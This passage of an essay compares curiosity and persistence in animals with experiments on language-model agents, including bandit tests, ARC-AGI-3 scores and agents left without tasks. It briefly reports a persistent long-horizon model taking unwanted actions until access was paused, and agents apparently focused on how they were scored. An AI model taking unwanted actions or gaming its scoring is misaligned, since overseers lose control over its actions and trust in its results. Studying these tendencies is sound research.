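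Wang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its score fell slightly, to 72.4%. But they asked for brief solutions in the same prompt, which may have worked against the request to persist, so this isn't strong evidence that such instructions fail.

### Trying again from the start

Persistence can also come from a scaffold, the ordinary software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly. A programming scaffold might run tests after each attempt and call the model again with the error messages until the tests pass. The scaffold would keep calling the model even if every reply described the task as hopeless.

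We can use the figures from Wang and colleagues to estimate how much repeated attempts help. Without the penalty, QwQ solved an average of 38.3% of the competition problems in a single attempt. The chance of at least one correct answer was 53.7% in 4 attempts, 58.5% in 8 and 62.7% in 16. Even 16 attempts were often not enough because QwQ could solve some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 38.3% chance of success, 16 attempts would almost always be enough.

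Each failure is therefore evidence that the problem is one of the hard ones. After four failures, the next four attempts solved about 10% of the remaining problems, or 2.6% per attempt. After eight failures, the next eight solved another 10%, or about 1.3% per attempt. If a correct answer earns 100 points and each attempt loses 2, the scaffold should give up after roughly eight failures.

This calculation assumes that the scaffold can tell whether an answer is correct. Software tests make that possible for some programming tasks. Without such a check, more attempts only produce more answers to choose from.

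### Training a model to persist

Prompts and scaffolds matter less if training has already made a model persistent. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 on a wide variety of multi-step problem-solving, and describes GPT-5 as thorough by default. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had told earlier models to be thorough and get the full picture before replying, which helped. With GPT-5, the same instruction led to repeated searches on small tasks when the model already had enough information, and Cursor got better results after softening it.

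OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. In response, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added safeguards, and then partly restored access.

When an agent should stop to ask also depends on what it is about to do. OpenAI advises developers to have GPT-5 ask for confirmation much more readily before making a payment or deleting a file than before running a search. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of what the user wants, and interrupting the user loses 5 points. If an unwanted search loses 1 point, searching without asking loses only 0.05 points on average, so the agent should go ahead. But if deleting the wrong file loses 1,000 points, the average loss from going ahead is 50 points, and the agent should ask first.

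## Have separately evolved animals arrived at the same drives?

If different groups of animals evolved curiosity independently, that would suggest that curiosity is hard to do without. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar features convergent evolution. Birds and bats both have wings, for example, although their last common ancestor had none. But two species that inherited a feature from a common ancestor count as only one case of its evolution, however different they look today.

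### Similar inventions in distant relatives

People often cite apes, crows, parrots and octopuses as examples of intelligent animals. The last common ancestor of apes and birds was a land animal that lived before the dinosaurs. The ancestors of octopuses split off much earlier, when animals probably had only very simple nervous systems.

A talent for inventing new behaviour seems to have evolved more than once. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that it is concentrated in a few groups of birds and primates that aren't close relatives. In two famous cases, blue tits learned to open milk bottles and a young macaque began washing potatoes. If these groups had inherited their inventiveness from a common ancestor, we would expect many more of their relatives to have it.

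Similar inventions can have different causes, though. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a basket out of a tube. Her species regularly makes hooked tools, which may have helped her. Orangutans don't, but Laumer, Call and colleagues gave five captive orangutans the same task and found that they can invent the hook too (*Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, 2018).

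### Choosing news over food

A better way to look for a drive is to offer animals information they can't use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two rhesus monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later, the monkey received a big or small drink of water, with equal chances whichever target it had chosen. Before the drink arrived, one target led to a symbol that showed its size, while the other led to a symbol unrelated to its size. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80% of the time, and the other monkey was choosing it almost always.

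Knowing the size of the drink might have made the water itself more enjoyable, for example by giving the monkey time to tense its cheek muscles. In a second task, the monkeys therefore always learned the size from a symbol well before the water came, and could choose only whether to learn it even earlier. They preferred to know as soon as possible. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so they weren't just attached to a colour. The researchers also recorded 47 brain cells that probably release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Cells that signalled the prospect of more water tended to signal the prospect of information too.

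The monkeys gave up nothing for the information, so this experiment shows that they preferred it but not how strongly. In other experiments, the informative option gives less reward. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments of both kinds and reports robust preferences for information in people, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it gives a fifth as much food. If the other option gave a bird 50 meals in 100 choices, the informative one would give it 10.

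These animals may want good news more than information, as Gershman suggested of the pigeons in the 1974 experiment. A pigeon may like the light that signals food much more than it dislikes the light that signals none. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons don't seem to seek information when the only clear signal is a bad one, which supports this explanation. But rats prefer information even when no distinct signal shows that food is coming. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* found brain responses in people that could mean they find information rewarding in itself, or that they enjoy looking forward to a win.

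Even if all these species had the same motive, they might have inherited it. Mammals and birds both prefer useless information, so either their common ancestor did too or the preference evolved at least twice. Goldfish showed no such preference, but their ancestors split off before those of mammals and birds diverged, so the result fits either explanation. Goldfish do learn to associate signals with rewards, so the researchers who tested them suggest that other species evolved a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty. Lizards and turtles are more closely related to birds than to mammals. If they also had no preference for useless information, birds and mammals would be more likely to have evolved theirs separately.

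Octopuses would provide the best test, because their last common ancestor with mammals probably had nothing like curiosity. But Ajuwon and colleagues found no data from this kind of experiment for octopuses or any other invertebrate.

### Curious in the zoo, cautious in the forest

Orangutans complicate any simple link between intelligence and curiosity. In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans* (2015), Forss, Schuppli and colleagues put unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed the animals with motion-triggered cameras. Wild orangutans in both Borneo and Sumatra gradually came closer but avoided touching the objects for months, whereas zoo orangutans approached immediately.

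Caroline Schuppli also left a red flag, plastic fruit and a stuffed toy in a Sumatran forest. She recalls in the Max Planck Society's *Curious kids* that the orangutans were "making huge circles in the forest to avoid the experiment".

Her group then tried a less foreign object, a hollow log filled with local honey. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity* (Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues, 2023) reports 170 trials with 23 wild orangutans. The animals approached in 64% of trials but touched the log in only 8%, and 43% of those touches were with a tool. Young orangutans looked at it for an average of 233 seconds, mothers for 103 and adult males for 34. The young were also more likely than the males to scratch themselves or make calls that suggest agitation. The researchers note that crows and parrots, among the most inventive birds, also combine exploration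 with a strong fear of new things.

Captivity seems to bring out abilities that wild orangutans seldom use. In *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) compared about 12,000 episodes of exploration by 51 animals. They counted 123 kinds of exploratory action in zoos and 63 in the wild. Zoo orangutans used a wider variety of actions even on natural objects available in both places. The actions seen in both settings first appeared at about the same ages.

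Curiosity is also linked to success, at least in captivity. Damerius, Graber and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability*, found that it was the only factor that predicted how well 61 captive orangutans solved problems. But the researchers call curiosity in orangutans an artefact of captivity, because it is so rare in the wild.

One explanation is that captive animals have food, safety and spare time, so they lose little by exploring. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* describes a similar difference in hyenas. Captive hyenas are less afraid of new things than wild ones, explore more, and do better on some problems. Captive animals may also be bored, but these comparisons can't separate boredom from spare time, because either could lead to more exploration.

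Wild orangutans can also get by with little curiosity because they learn from each other. According to *The reluctant innovator* (2016), the young avoid exploring by themselves and acquire nearly all their skills through exploration prompted by others. A population can still have many inventions because its members pass on each one. In the honey experiment, a companion was also approaching the log in 11 of the 14 trials in which an orangutan touched it, compared with 93 of the 170 trials overall. With so few touches, this difference could be due to chance.

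A young orangutan whose mother knows which fruits are safe doesn't have to find out by eating them. It still explores, but mostly things that an experienced animal has drawn its attention to.

### Trying longer or trying more things

Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, gave 103 captive orangutans a honey puzzle with four tasks. The easiest was to pull out a stick, and the hardest was to push a rope into a curved channel. Eleven animals solved none of the tasks, and ten solved the hardest.

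The time an orangutan spent exploring the puzzle accounted for 9% of the differences in success, while the variety of its actions accounted for 27%. Variety was useful mainly on the relevant parts of the puzzle, where it accounted for 36% of the differences, compared with 3% on irrelevant parts. The ten animals that solved the hardest task explored in more varied ways than the others, but not for longer.

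This doesn't show that persistence is useless. Damerius and colleagues point out that the most successful orangutans stopped exploring once they had found a solution and spent their remaining time getting honey. An animal could therefore explore only briefly because it gave up or because it succeeded. Variety is also hard to interpret, because trying many relevant actions may lead to success, but an animal that already understands the puzzle will probably try more of them. Damerius and colleagues mention earlier studies of hyenas and birds that also linked variety to problem-solving.

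### When does curiosity pay?

All of these animals have to learn within a single lifetime, using a brain they can't copy. So even if curiosity had evolved separately in every one of them, this would show only that it suits agents with those limits.

The essayist Gwern makes this argument in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which expands a comment on Soares's post. He thinks curiosity develops only when several conditions hold:

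- **The world contains novelty that the agent can learn from.** If nothing ever changed, evolution or training could build in the right behaviour from the start. If everything were random, there would be nothing to learn.
- **The agent can act on what it learns.** Plants are never curious, because they can do so little with a discovery.
- **The agent has a memory.** Otherwise it loses each discovery at once.
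- **The agent lives long enough to benefit.** Gwern thinks this is why the young are more curious than the old.

He adds that an agent may need little or no curiosity if it can get experience in a way that takes less effort or risk. Wild orangutans fit this condition well, because their mothers and companions spare them much of the risk of exploring alone.

Whether a skill is worth learning depends partly on how long an animal has left to live. Suppose an animal needs 20 hours of practice to learn a way of opening nuts that saves it 10 minutes a day. It would take 120 days to recover the practice time, so learning the method makes sense for an animal with ten years left but not for one with only 100 days. If 1,000 robots could all use the skill as soon as one of them had learned it, they would together save 10,000 minutes a day and recover the practice time in about three hours.

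The young orangutans' long looks at the log are consistent with Gwern's account, though older orangutans may look less because they have seen more logs. Octopuses could be a harder case because two facts about them suggest different predictions. Many species live only briefly, which leaves less time to benefit from a discovery, so we might expect them not to be curious. But young octopuses also grow up without parents to teach them, so they lack one of the orangutan's easier ways of gaining experience, which might make curiosity more useful. We can't tell from Gwern's conditions whether the short life or the lack of teaching matters more.

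### The cat and the robot cat

Gwern's main example is play. A kitten stumbles over its own paws as it pounces on imaginary prey. An adult cat that hunted so badly would starve, so kittens practise while they can fail without starving. Each generation has to learn by practice because a trained adult brain can't be copied into a kitten, and the cat genome can't store everything an adult has learned.

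Engineers could train a robot cat's neural network once and then copy it into every new body. Each copy would still have to adjust to small differences, such as a stiff leg, but engineers could prepare the network for this by training it in simulations that gave it a slightly different body every time. A real body would then be just one more variation. Gwern estimates that the robot would be ready after seconds or minutes, while a newborn kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent adult.

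If that didn't work, the robots could pool their experience. Each could send a record of what it sensed and did to a shared training program, which would update all of them. A cat can't give her kittens her memories of hunting, though she can let them watch her hunt.

| What makes curiosity pay | For a kitten | For one of many robot cats |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty it can learn from | Almost everything | Things that no robot has recorded |
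| Memory | Its own | Its own and the shared records |
| Time to benefit | The rest of its life | As long as any copy is in use |
| Cheaper experience | Watching its mother | Copied skills, shared records and simulations |

Copying doesn't explain where the skills came from. Some robot, real or simulated, had to practise pouncing before any of them could do it well. The example is therefore better evidence that each individual doesn't need to play than that exploration is unnecessary. The original network could have explored at random or used one of the rules that sent the fuse robot to a different cupboard, and its copies would not have to repeat the process.

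Gwern suggests that robots could also learn from human curiosity and mistakes. He estimates that people have recorded hundreds of thousands of years of video, including many foolish stunts, and thinks this may provide so much data that a machine has little need to explore for itself.

### A fleet of fanatics

A group can explore thoroughly even if none of its members is curious. When the fuse robot used Thompson sampling, which means acting on a randomly drawn belief, it visited the less familiar cupboard B 38% of the time. If its owner had 100 copies, about 38 could go to B and the rest to A, and they would then combine their results. An observer who followed one robot would see no curiosity, because the robot would act as if it were certain which cupboard was better.

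Gwern compares such agents to closed-minded fanatics. Their stubbornness is useful when a discovery takes many steps. Suppose a fuse is at the end of a route with ten junctions, each with two exits. A robot that tosses a coin at every junction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. A robot that is certain the fuse is there goes straight to it. Even if the evidence makes that belief only 1% likely, one of 100 copies could act on it and report back.

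A fleet can also survive tests that would be foolish for a single agent. If one robot out of 100 presses a dangerous button and is destroyed, the other 99 can learn not to press it. This works only if the damage is limited to the robot that made the mistake, so a fleet can't safely test whether a gas leak will blow up the warehouse.

Fruit flies may explore in a similar way. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, used recordings from nine flies that walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads held still. Some flies turned left more often, and others turned right more often. Activity in one part of a fly's brain weakly predicted which way it would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

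The researchers then trained a simulated fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards, including novelty, prediction error and empowerment, and put it on a simulated ball. Nine of the rewards produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") gave the best overall match. It rewards an agent for developing a set of habits distinct enough that an observer could tell which one it was following from its surroundings and sensations.

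| Accuracy in predicting the next turn | Real flies | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| From brain or network activity | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| From recent movement | 60.5% | 74.7% |

A random guess would be right 50% of the time. DIAYN's turns were much easier to predict than a real fly's, but in both cases predictions from internal activity were about 1.1 times as accurate as predictions from movement. Nine of DIAYN's habits also varied in their preference for left or right, similarly to the nine flies. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a fly's small brain may have room for only one fairly fixed way of exploring, and that different flies together explore more than any one could.

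This is possible, but we can't learn much about why flies differ from nine flies turning in the dark. They may lean left or right for reasons unrelated to exploration. Flies also can't pool their discoveries as robots can, so a fly gains nothing when another searches elsewhere. Evolution could still favour a mother whose offspring behave differently from one another, because some would then be likely to survive whatever the conditions.

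### Which limits do machines share with animals?

Robots that copy what one machine has learned also share the gaps in its training. If someone introduces a new kind of lock, it is new to every robot in the fleet, and one of them has to try it or learn about it from someone else. A simulation can help only if its designers already know how the lock works.

Machines also have to wait for results. A thousand copies of a machine can test a thousand kinds of paint at once, but if it takes five years to find out whether a paint prevents rust, they all have to wait five years. Their computing power is also limited. A robot that can plan only three steps ahead may still benefit from a reward for going somewhere new, as the simulated birds did.

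Some machines won't be able to share what they learn. A home robot might have to keep its recordings private, and a probe beneath the ice of a distant moon might be out of contact for months. The probe would have only one body to lose and could not learn from other copies what lay ahead. It would be much like a young animal exploring alone, except that it would start with everything its makers had been able to copy into it.

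## Do language-model agents show these drives, and do they need them?

A language model starts out with a great deal of knowledge because its developers train it to predict human text. That text records what people found out by exploring, such as which berries are poisonous and why a program crashes. For many tasks, the model can use those discoveries instead of exploring.

Training text also contains people's accounts of being curious, bored and determined. A model can therefore write that it badly wants to know what is in a box, whether or not it has anything like that desire. Biologists have only a raccoon's behaviour to go on. A language model will also answer questions about its motives, but its answers may reveal only how people talk.

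### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a language model controls the fuse robot and says it is curious about a sealed box. This shows that the model has learned what a curious person would say. Its behaviour is better evidence of curiosity, particularly if it gives up points to open a box that can't help it. Researchers can also help identify what causes the behaviour by strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity inside the network and seeing whether the robot opens more boxes or fewer. To learn whether the model needs the tendency, they would have to remove it and count how many fuses the robot still delivers.

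A model could talk about curiosity constantly but never open a box to see what is inside. It could also open every box and do just as well after researchers stopped it from doing so, which would suggest that it didn't need to explore.

### Five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether models released in 2023 would explore without special training. Each model chose repeatedly among five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt included a record of earlier presses and their results, so the model could learn from them even though its network never changed.

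With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed buttons 500 times in each of 20 runs. In more than 60% of the runs, it committed too early and never pressed the best button again after the first few rounds. The greedy rule fails in the same way. Such a run earns about 200 rewards, while pressing the best button every time would earn about 300. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, by pressing all the buttons about equally often.

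Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed 32 prompts, and only one combination of model and prompt worked. That prompt gave GPT-4 a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, asked it to reason step by step, and supplied a table of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. Over 200 presses, GPT-4 earned about as much as Thompson sampling. When the researchers replaced the table with the raw record of presses and rewards, the prompt failed.

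GPT-4 could have worked out everything in the table from the record, so at least part of its problem was bookkeeping, which ordinary software can do for it. Because the successful runs included the hint, they aren't evidence that GPT-4 would explore without encouragement.

### Learning to ask useful questions

Training can improve exploration more generally. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ten kinds of task that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship, Mastermind, solving a murder mystery and handling a customer's complaint.

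In a training method called PAPRIKA, the model attempted most tasks 20 times. A program paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a worse one, and training made the model more likely to act as it had in the better attempt. Training on about 22,500 examples raised the model's average success rate by 47%.

To find out whether the model had learned anything general, they also trained it on all but one kind of task and tested it on the one left out. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% when the omitted task was a problem with levers, but it hardly improved when the omitted task was Mastermind.

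The lever problem is easier than Krishnamurthy's button problem in one respect, because the model didn't have to give up any reward to explore. It pulled levers 20 times and then named the best one, and only that final answer counted. A wrongly formatted reply also counted as a failure, so some of the model's gain may have come from better formatting.

The training did not reward novelty. The best attempt was the shortest successful one, so asking a question out of mere interest would have counted against the model. Tajwar and colleagues distinguish the curiosity in their paper's title from intrinsic motivation, because they wanted the model to gather only the information a task required.

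They did build something like curiosity into the program that chose the model's training tasks. It favoured kinds of task on which the model's results varied a lot relative to their average, since the model has little to learn from a task that always turns out the same way. It chose among them using UCB1, which adds a bonus for kinds it has seldom tried. In a test on twenty questions, this improved the average success rate by 1.4% compared with choosing tasks at random. An agent can benefit from such a preference even if it is built into the training program and not the agent.

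### A game without instructions

In a newer test, a player can't succeed without exploring. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a collection of small puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, and depending on the game it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. It has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each level builds on earlier ones.

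Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it at first sight. An agent's score on a level it completes is

*(actions a person needed ÷ actions the agent used)²,*

where the figure for people comes from a middling player among those who finished the level. The foundation caps the score so that an agent can't earn much extra by beating the human figure. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person keeps only 25% of the credit. One that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. Reasoning and calculation are free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

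Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose a person needs 10 actions on each level, and an agent spends 40 on the first because it tries everything. Its score for that level is 1/16, so the extra exploration lowers its score for the whole game by about 6 percentage points. If what it learns lets it finish the last level in 10 actions instead of 20, it gains 25 points. An agent whose only goal is a high score would therefore have a good reason to explore early.

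This makes the test a good measure of exploration but a poor test for a drive. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent as choosing its targets partly from "its own intrinsic drive", but in the prompt used at launch, the foundation told the model that its goal was to win. A model with that goal has a reason to find out how the game works even without an intrinsic drive. The raccoons looked curious because they kept opening doors after eating the marshmallow, but an agent can't keep exploring a level after winning, because the level ends.

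### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The next models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then set a record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September.

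All these scores are for games that the foundation keeps private. Astra's score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal scaffold that lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a scaffold that used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
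|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The network was the same in both columns, so whatever motivation Astra has was the same too. The gain came from letting Astra keep its earlier thinking. The forgetful bird also did better with a memory of where it had looked than with a bonus for going somewhere new.

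Other companies report similar effects with other models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) again used settings that preserve reasoning and condense long histories. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under official conditions. NVIDIA (2026) claims that its own scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

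With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a successful AI might need to explore much more than a person. An agent with a strong drive to investigate would probably have tried some things unrelated to winning. Astra's solutions were too short to include many such actions, at least when it had a game to win.

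The low scores in March aren't good evidence that the earlier models lacked curiosity, because the models may have had trouble perceiving the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games whose logic is as close as possible to that of five ARC-AGI-3 games. People no longer needed fewer steps than the models on these text games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also identifies perception, more than planning, as the problem.

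The foundation disagrees. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold built at Duke University, so the model could evidently perceive that game well enough. But the model scored 0.0% on another game with and without the scaffold, and perception may have been the problem there. The text games don't settle the question either, because their designers couldn't reproduce essentially spatial puzzles.

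### How different programs explored

Before the full release, the foundation ran a competition with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58%. The second-place program built a map of the situations it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both mainly tried as many promising actions as they could until something worked.

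That approach suited the rules of the time. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the competition ranked entrants by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Programs could take up to 96,000 steps in each hidden game. Under the present scoring, a program that took 5,000 actions on a level that people finish in 50 would get 0.01% of the credit, so the early scores aren't comparable with the later ones.

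The small network arguably had more of a drive than the language models that later beat it, because its designer built it to look for actions that changed the picture, whatever the game. But this was a crude guide, since an action can change the picture without bringing the player closer to winning.

Language-model entrants can guess what a game is about and test the guess. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three winners of a later round, all running open models. The first-place program had its model write and run Python code to examine the board. The second showed its model recent pictures of the board and asked for a short plan. When this second program fell back on exploratory clicks, fixed rules favoured small shapes that looked like buttons.

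Another rule in the second program stopped the model from wasting clicks. If clicking on a certain type of object never changed anything, the program ruled out that type for the rest of the level. A few lines of ordinary code thus did one of the things boredom does for people. Adding more code didn't always help, though. The winning team found that its hand-made tools made the model play worse, and the third-placed team's best run had most of its extra features switched off.

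Astra did much of this work itself. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation it devised, and in a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, one of its programs checked its predictions against what happened. Noticing a surprise and attending to it is part of curiosity's functional role. The program did this because Astra would lose the game if its model of the guards was wrong.

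Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, built a scaffold that made a tiny language model explore, then check what it had found, and then plan. With this scaffold, the model scored 0.2116 on the 25 public games and solved four of them. Without the exploration phase, it scored 0, the same as random play.

This supports the claim that an agent has to explore an unfamiliar game, but the scaffold told the model when to explore, so the experiment removed a programmed step, not a drive. It may not be a fair test of exploring either. Liew also found that simple strategies could beat every public game, ten of them in a single blind step, and it is hard to see why random play would score 0 on such games.

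### Persisting through 605 deaths

Language-model agents can also be very persistent. The Ukrainian news article *ШІ-агенти Google першими у світі отримали унікальне досягнення в Minecraft* (24tv.ua) reports that Google put four Gemini 4 Argon agents into the video game Minecraft with the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. Players normally have to collect rare materials and find a hidden fortress before they can reach the dragon.

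The agents succeeded after a little over 27 hours. They wrote their own programs, used the game's chat to divide the work, and died 605 times in total, or about once every 11 minutes per agent. They spent roughly half the time reaching the dragon and half fighting it.

A person would probably need a lot of determination to keep playing after so many deaths. Google had told the agents to win, and a death in the game normally sets a player back without ending the attempt, so trying again made sense for the same reason as with the jammed locker. Because the goal came from Google, the agents' persistence doesn't show that they valued finishing for its own sake. Researchers could test whether they did by telling them halfway through that the dragon no longer mattered.

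### Agents with nothing to do

Another way to look for drives is to give agents no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory, a way to message a human operator and permission to choose what to do. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its notes from one cycle became its input for the next.

The agents kept busy in all 18 runs. In seven runs they set themselves projects. One agent running OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food, designed a search method based on that behavior, wrote a program for it and checked the program for bugs, though it couldn't run it. In four runs the agents experimented on themselves, and in the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature. Every run with GPT-5 or o3 produced projects, while every run with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

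The prompt may explain why these agents seemed curious, when an agent with no interests might have written a line or two and stopped. It described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator confirmed that it was there to explore without guidance. The agent then recorded its own definition of curiosity as a drive to reduce uncertainty.

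The agents also couldn't stop, because Szeider's software called the model again after every reply. Their persistence therefore came from the software. It could also warn an agent whose notes were becoming too repetitive, though it rarely did so in runs this short. An experiment on boredom would have to let the agents end the session, or give them a dull job and something else to do.

Each model's consistency is also less impressive than it first appears, because Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, so similar prompts should produce similar behaviour. Low randomness can't be the whole explanation, since Grok 4 had the least and still behaved in all three ways. Szeider thinks the behaviour most plausibly comes from the models' training on human text.

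One run gives a small example of why an agent's account of itself needs checking. The Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes about itself. Only afterwards did it explain that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so, and nobody examined the network for evidence of one.

Szeider also had each model read the records of all the runs and rate how much the agent in them experienced, from 1 for nothing to 10 for a full human level. He switched the model running the agent, so that the new model inherited the conversation and rated it as its own. GPT-5 gave the records of Claude Sonnet 4 an average of 3.7, while Grok 4 gave them 9.3. Both rated the same records, so the difference came from the raters. The ratings concern experience rather than curiosity, but a model's claims about its motives could be just as unreliable.

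### Internal states that resemble emotions

Looking inside a model avoids some of these problems. Researchers can find a pattern of activity that goes with an emotion such as fear, then strengthen it to see how the model's output changes, a method called steering. If strengthening a pattern for boredom made an agent abandon its task, that would show that the pattern affects what the agent does.

The boredom still might not be the agent's own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear as belonging to a character in a story or to the user. A model has to represent other people's feelings to predict what they will write. Strengthening the pattern may therefore change the output because the model now predicts what a bored person would write, and a bored person might well quit.

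The paper argues that a pattern is evidence of an agent's own emotion only if it depends on that agent's history and circumstances. Suppose the fuse robot has checked the same empty shelf 500 times. Researchers could compare its boredom pattern with the pattern in a copy that had only read another robot's log of 500 checks. If the pattern was just as strong in both, it would probably represent what such work is like for someone. If it was much stronger in the robot that had done the checking, and made that robot look for other work, that would be better evidence of something like boredom.

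Even this comparison has a weakness. A language model usually receives its history as text, so the robot's record of its own checks may look much like the other robot's log, apart from who did the checking. The researchers would have to show that the model treats the two differently for reasons other than the wording.

### A drive, an imitation or a learned means?

When a language-model agent investigates something, there are three likely explanations. It may have a drive to find things out. It may be imitating what a curious character would do. Or it may have learned that investigating tends to help with its tasks, as PAPRIKA was designed to teach. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents it studied seemed mainly to want to understand how they were scored, and any of the three could explain that.

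The test of useless information can help separate them. Suppose the fuse robot already has its fuse, knows that the contents of 100 sealed boxes can never matter, and loses 0.1 points for each box it opens. Researchers could run the test once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that asks the model to play an incurious clerk. They could also include boxes that might hold something useful.

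| | Learned means | Imitation | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful boxes, clerk's role | Opens them | May leave them shut | Opens them |
| Useless boxes, ordinary prompt | Leaves them shut | Depends on the character it adopts | Opens many |
| Useless boxes, clerk's role | Leaves them shut | Leaves them shut | Still tends to open some |

The results could still mislead, because a model that had learned to investigate because it usually helps might open the boxes out of habit. Repeating the offer may not rule this out, since the model's weights don't change during an ordinary test. Researchers would first have to train it further in an environment where opening boxes never helps.

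The clerk's role is also an imperfect test, because a curious person can act incurious when asked. If the robot left the boxes shut, researchers could check whether the internal pattern that normally makes it open them was still active. If it was, that would suggest the model was suppressing a drive.

"Imitation" is an awkward word for what a language model does. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, the philosopher Boisseau argued in 2024 that a language model isn't an imitator because it has no behaviour of its own to depart from, though the text it produces is an imitation. If training had given a model one character that opened useless boxes in every role and under every prompt, that character's curiosity would have all the effects of a drive. The fact that it came from human text wouldn't change what we should expect the agent to do.

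To test whether the agent needs this tendency, researchers could find the pattern that makes a model open useless boxes, suppress it, and have the model play ARC-AGI-3. If its score didn't change, the model could explore well without that pattern. If its score fell, they would still have to rule out general damage to the model, for example by suppressing an unrelated pattern just as strongly and by giving the model puzzles with all the rules written down. A model that failed only when it had to discover the rules itself would be the best evidence so far that a language-model agent needs something like curiosity.
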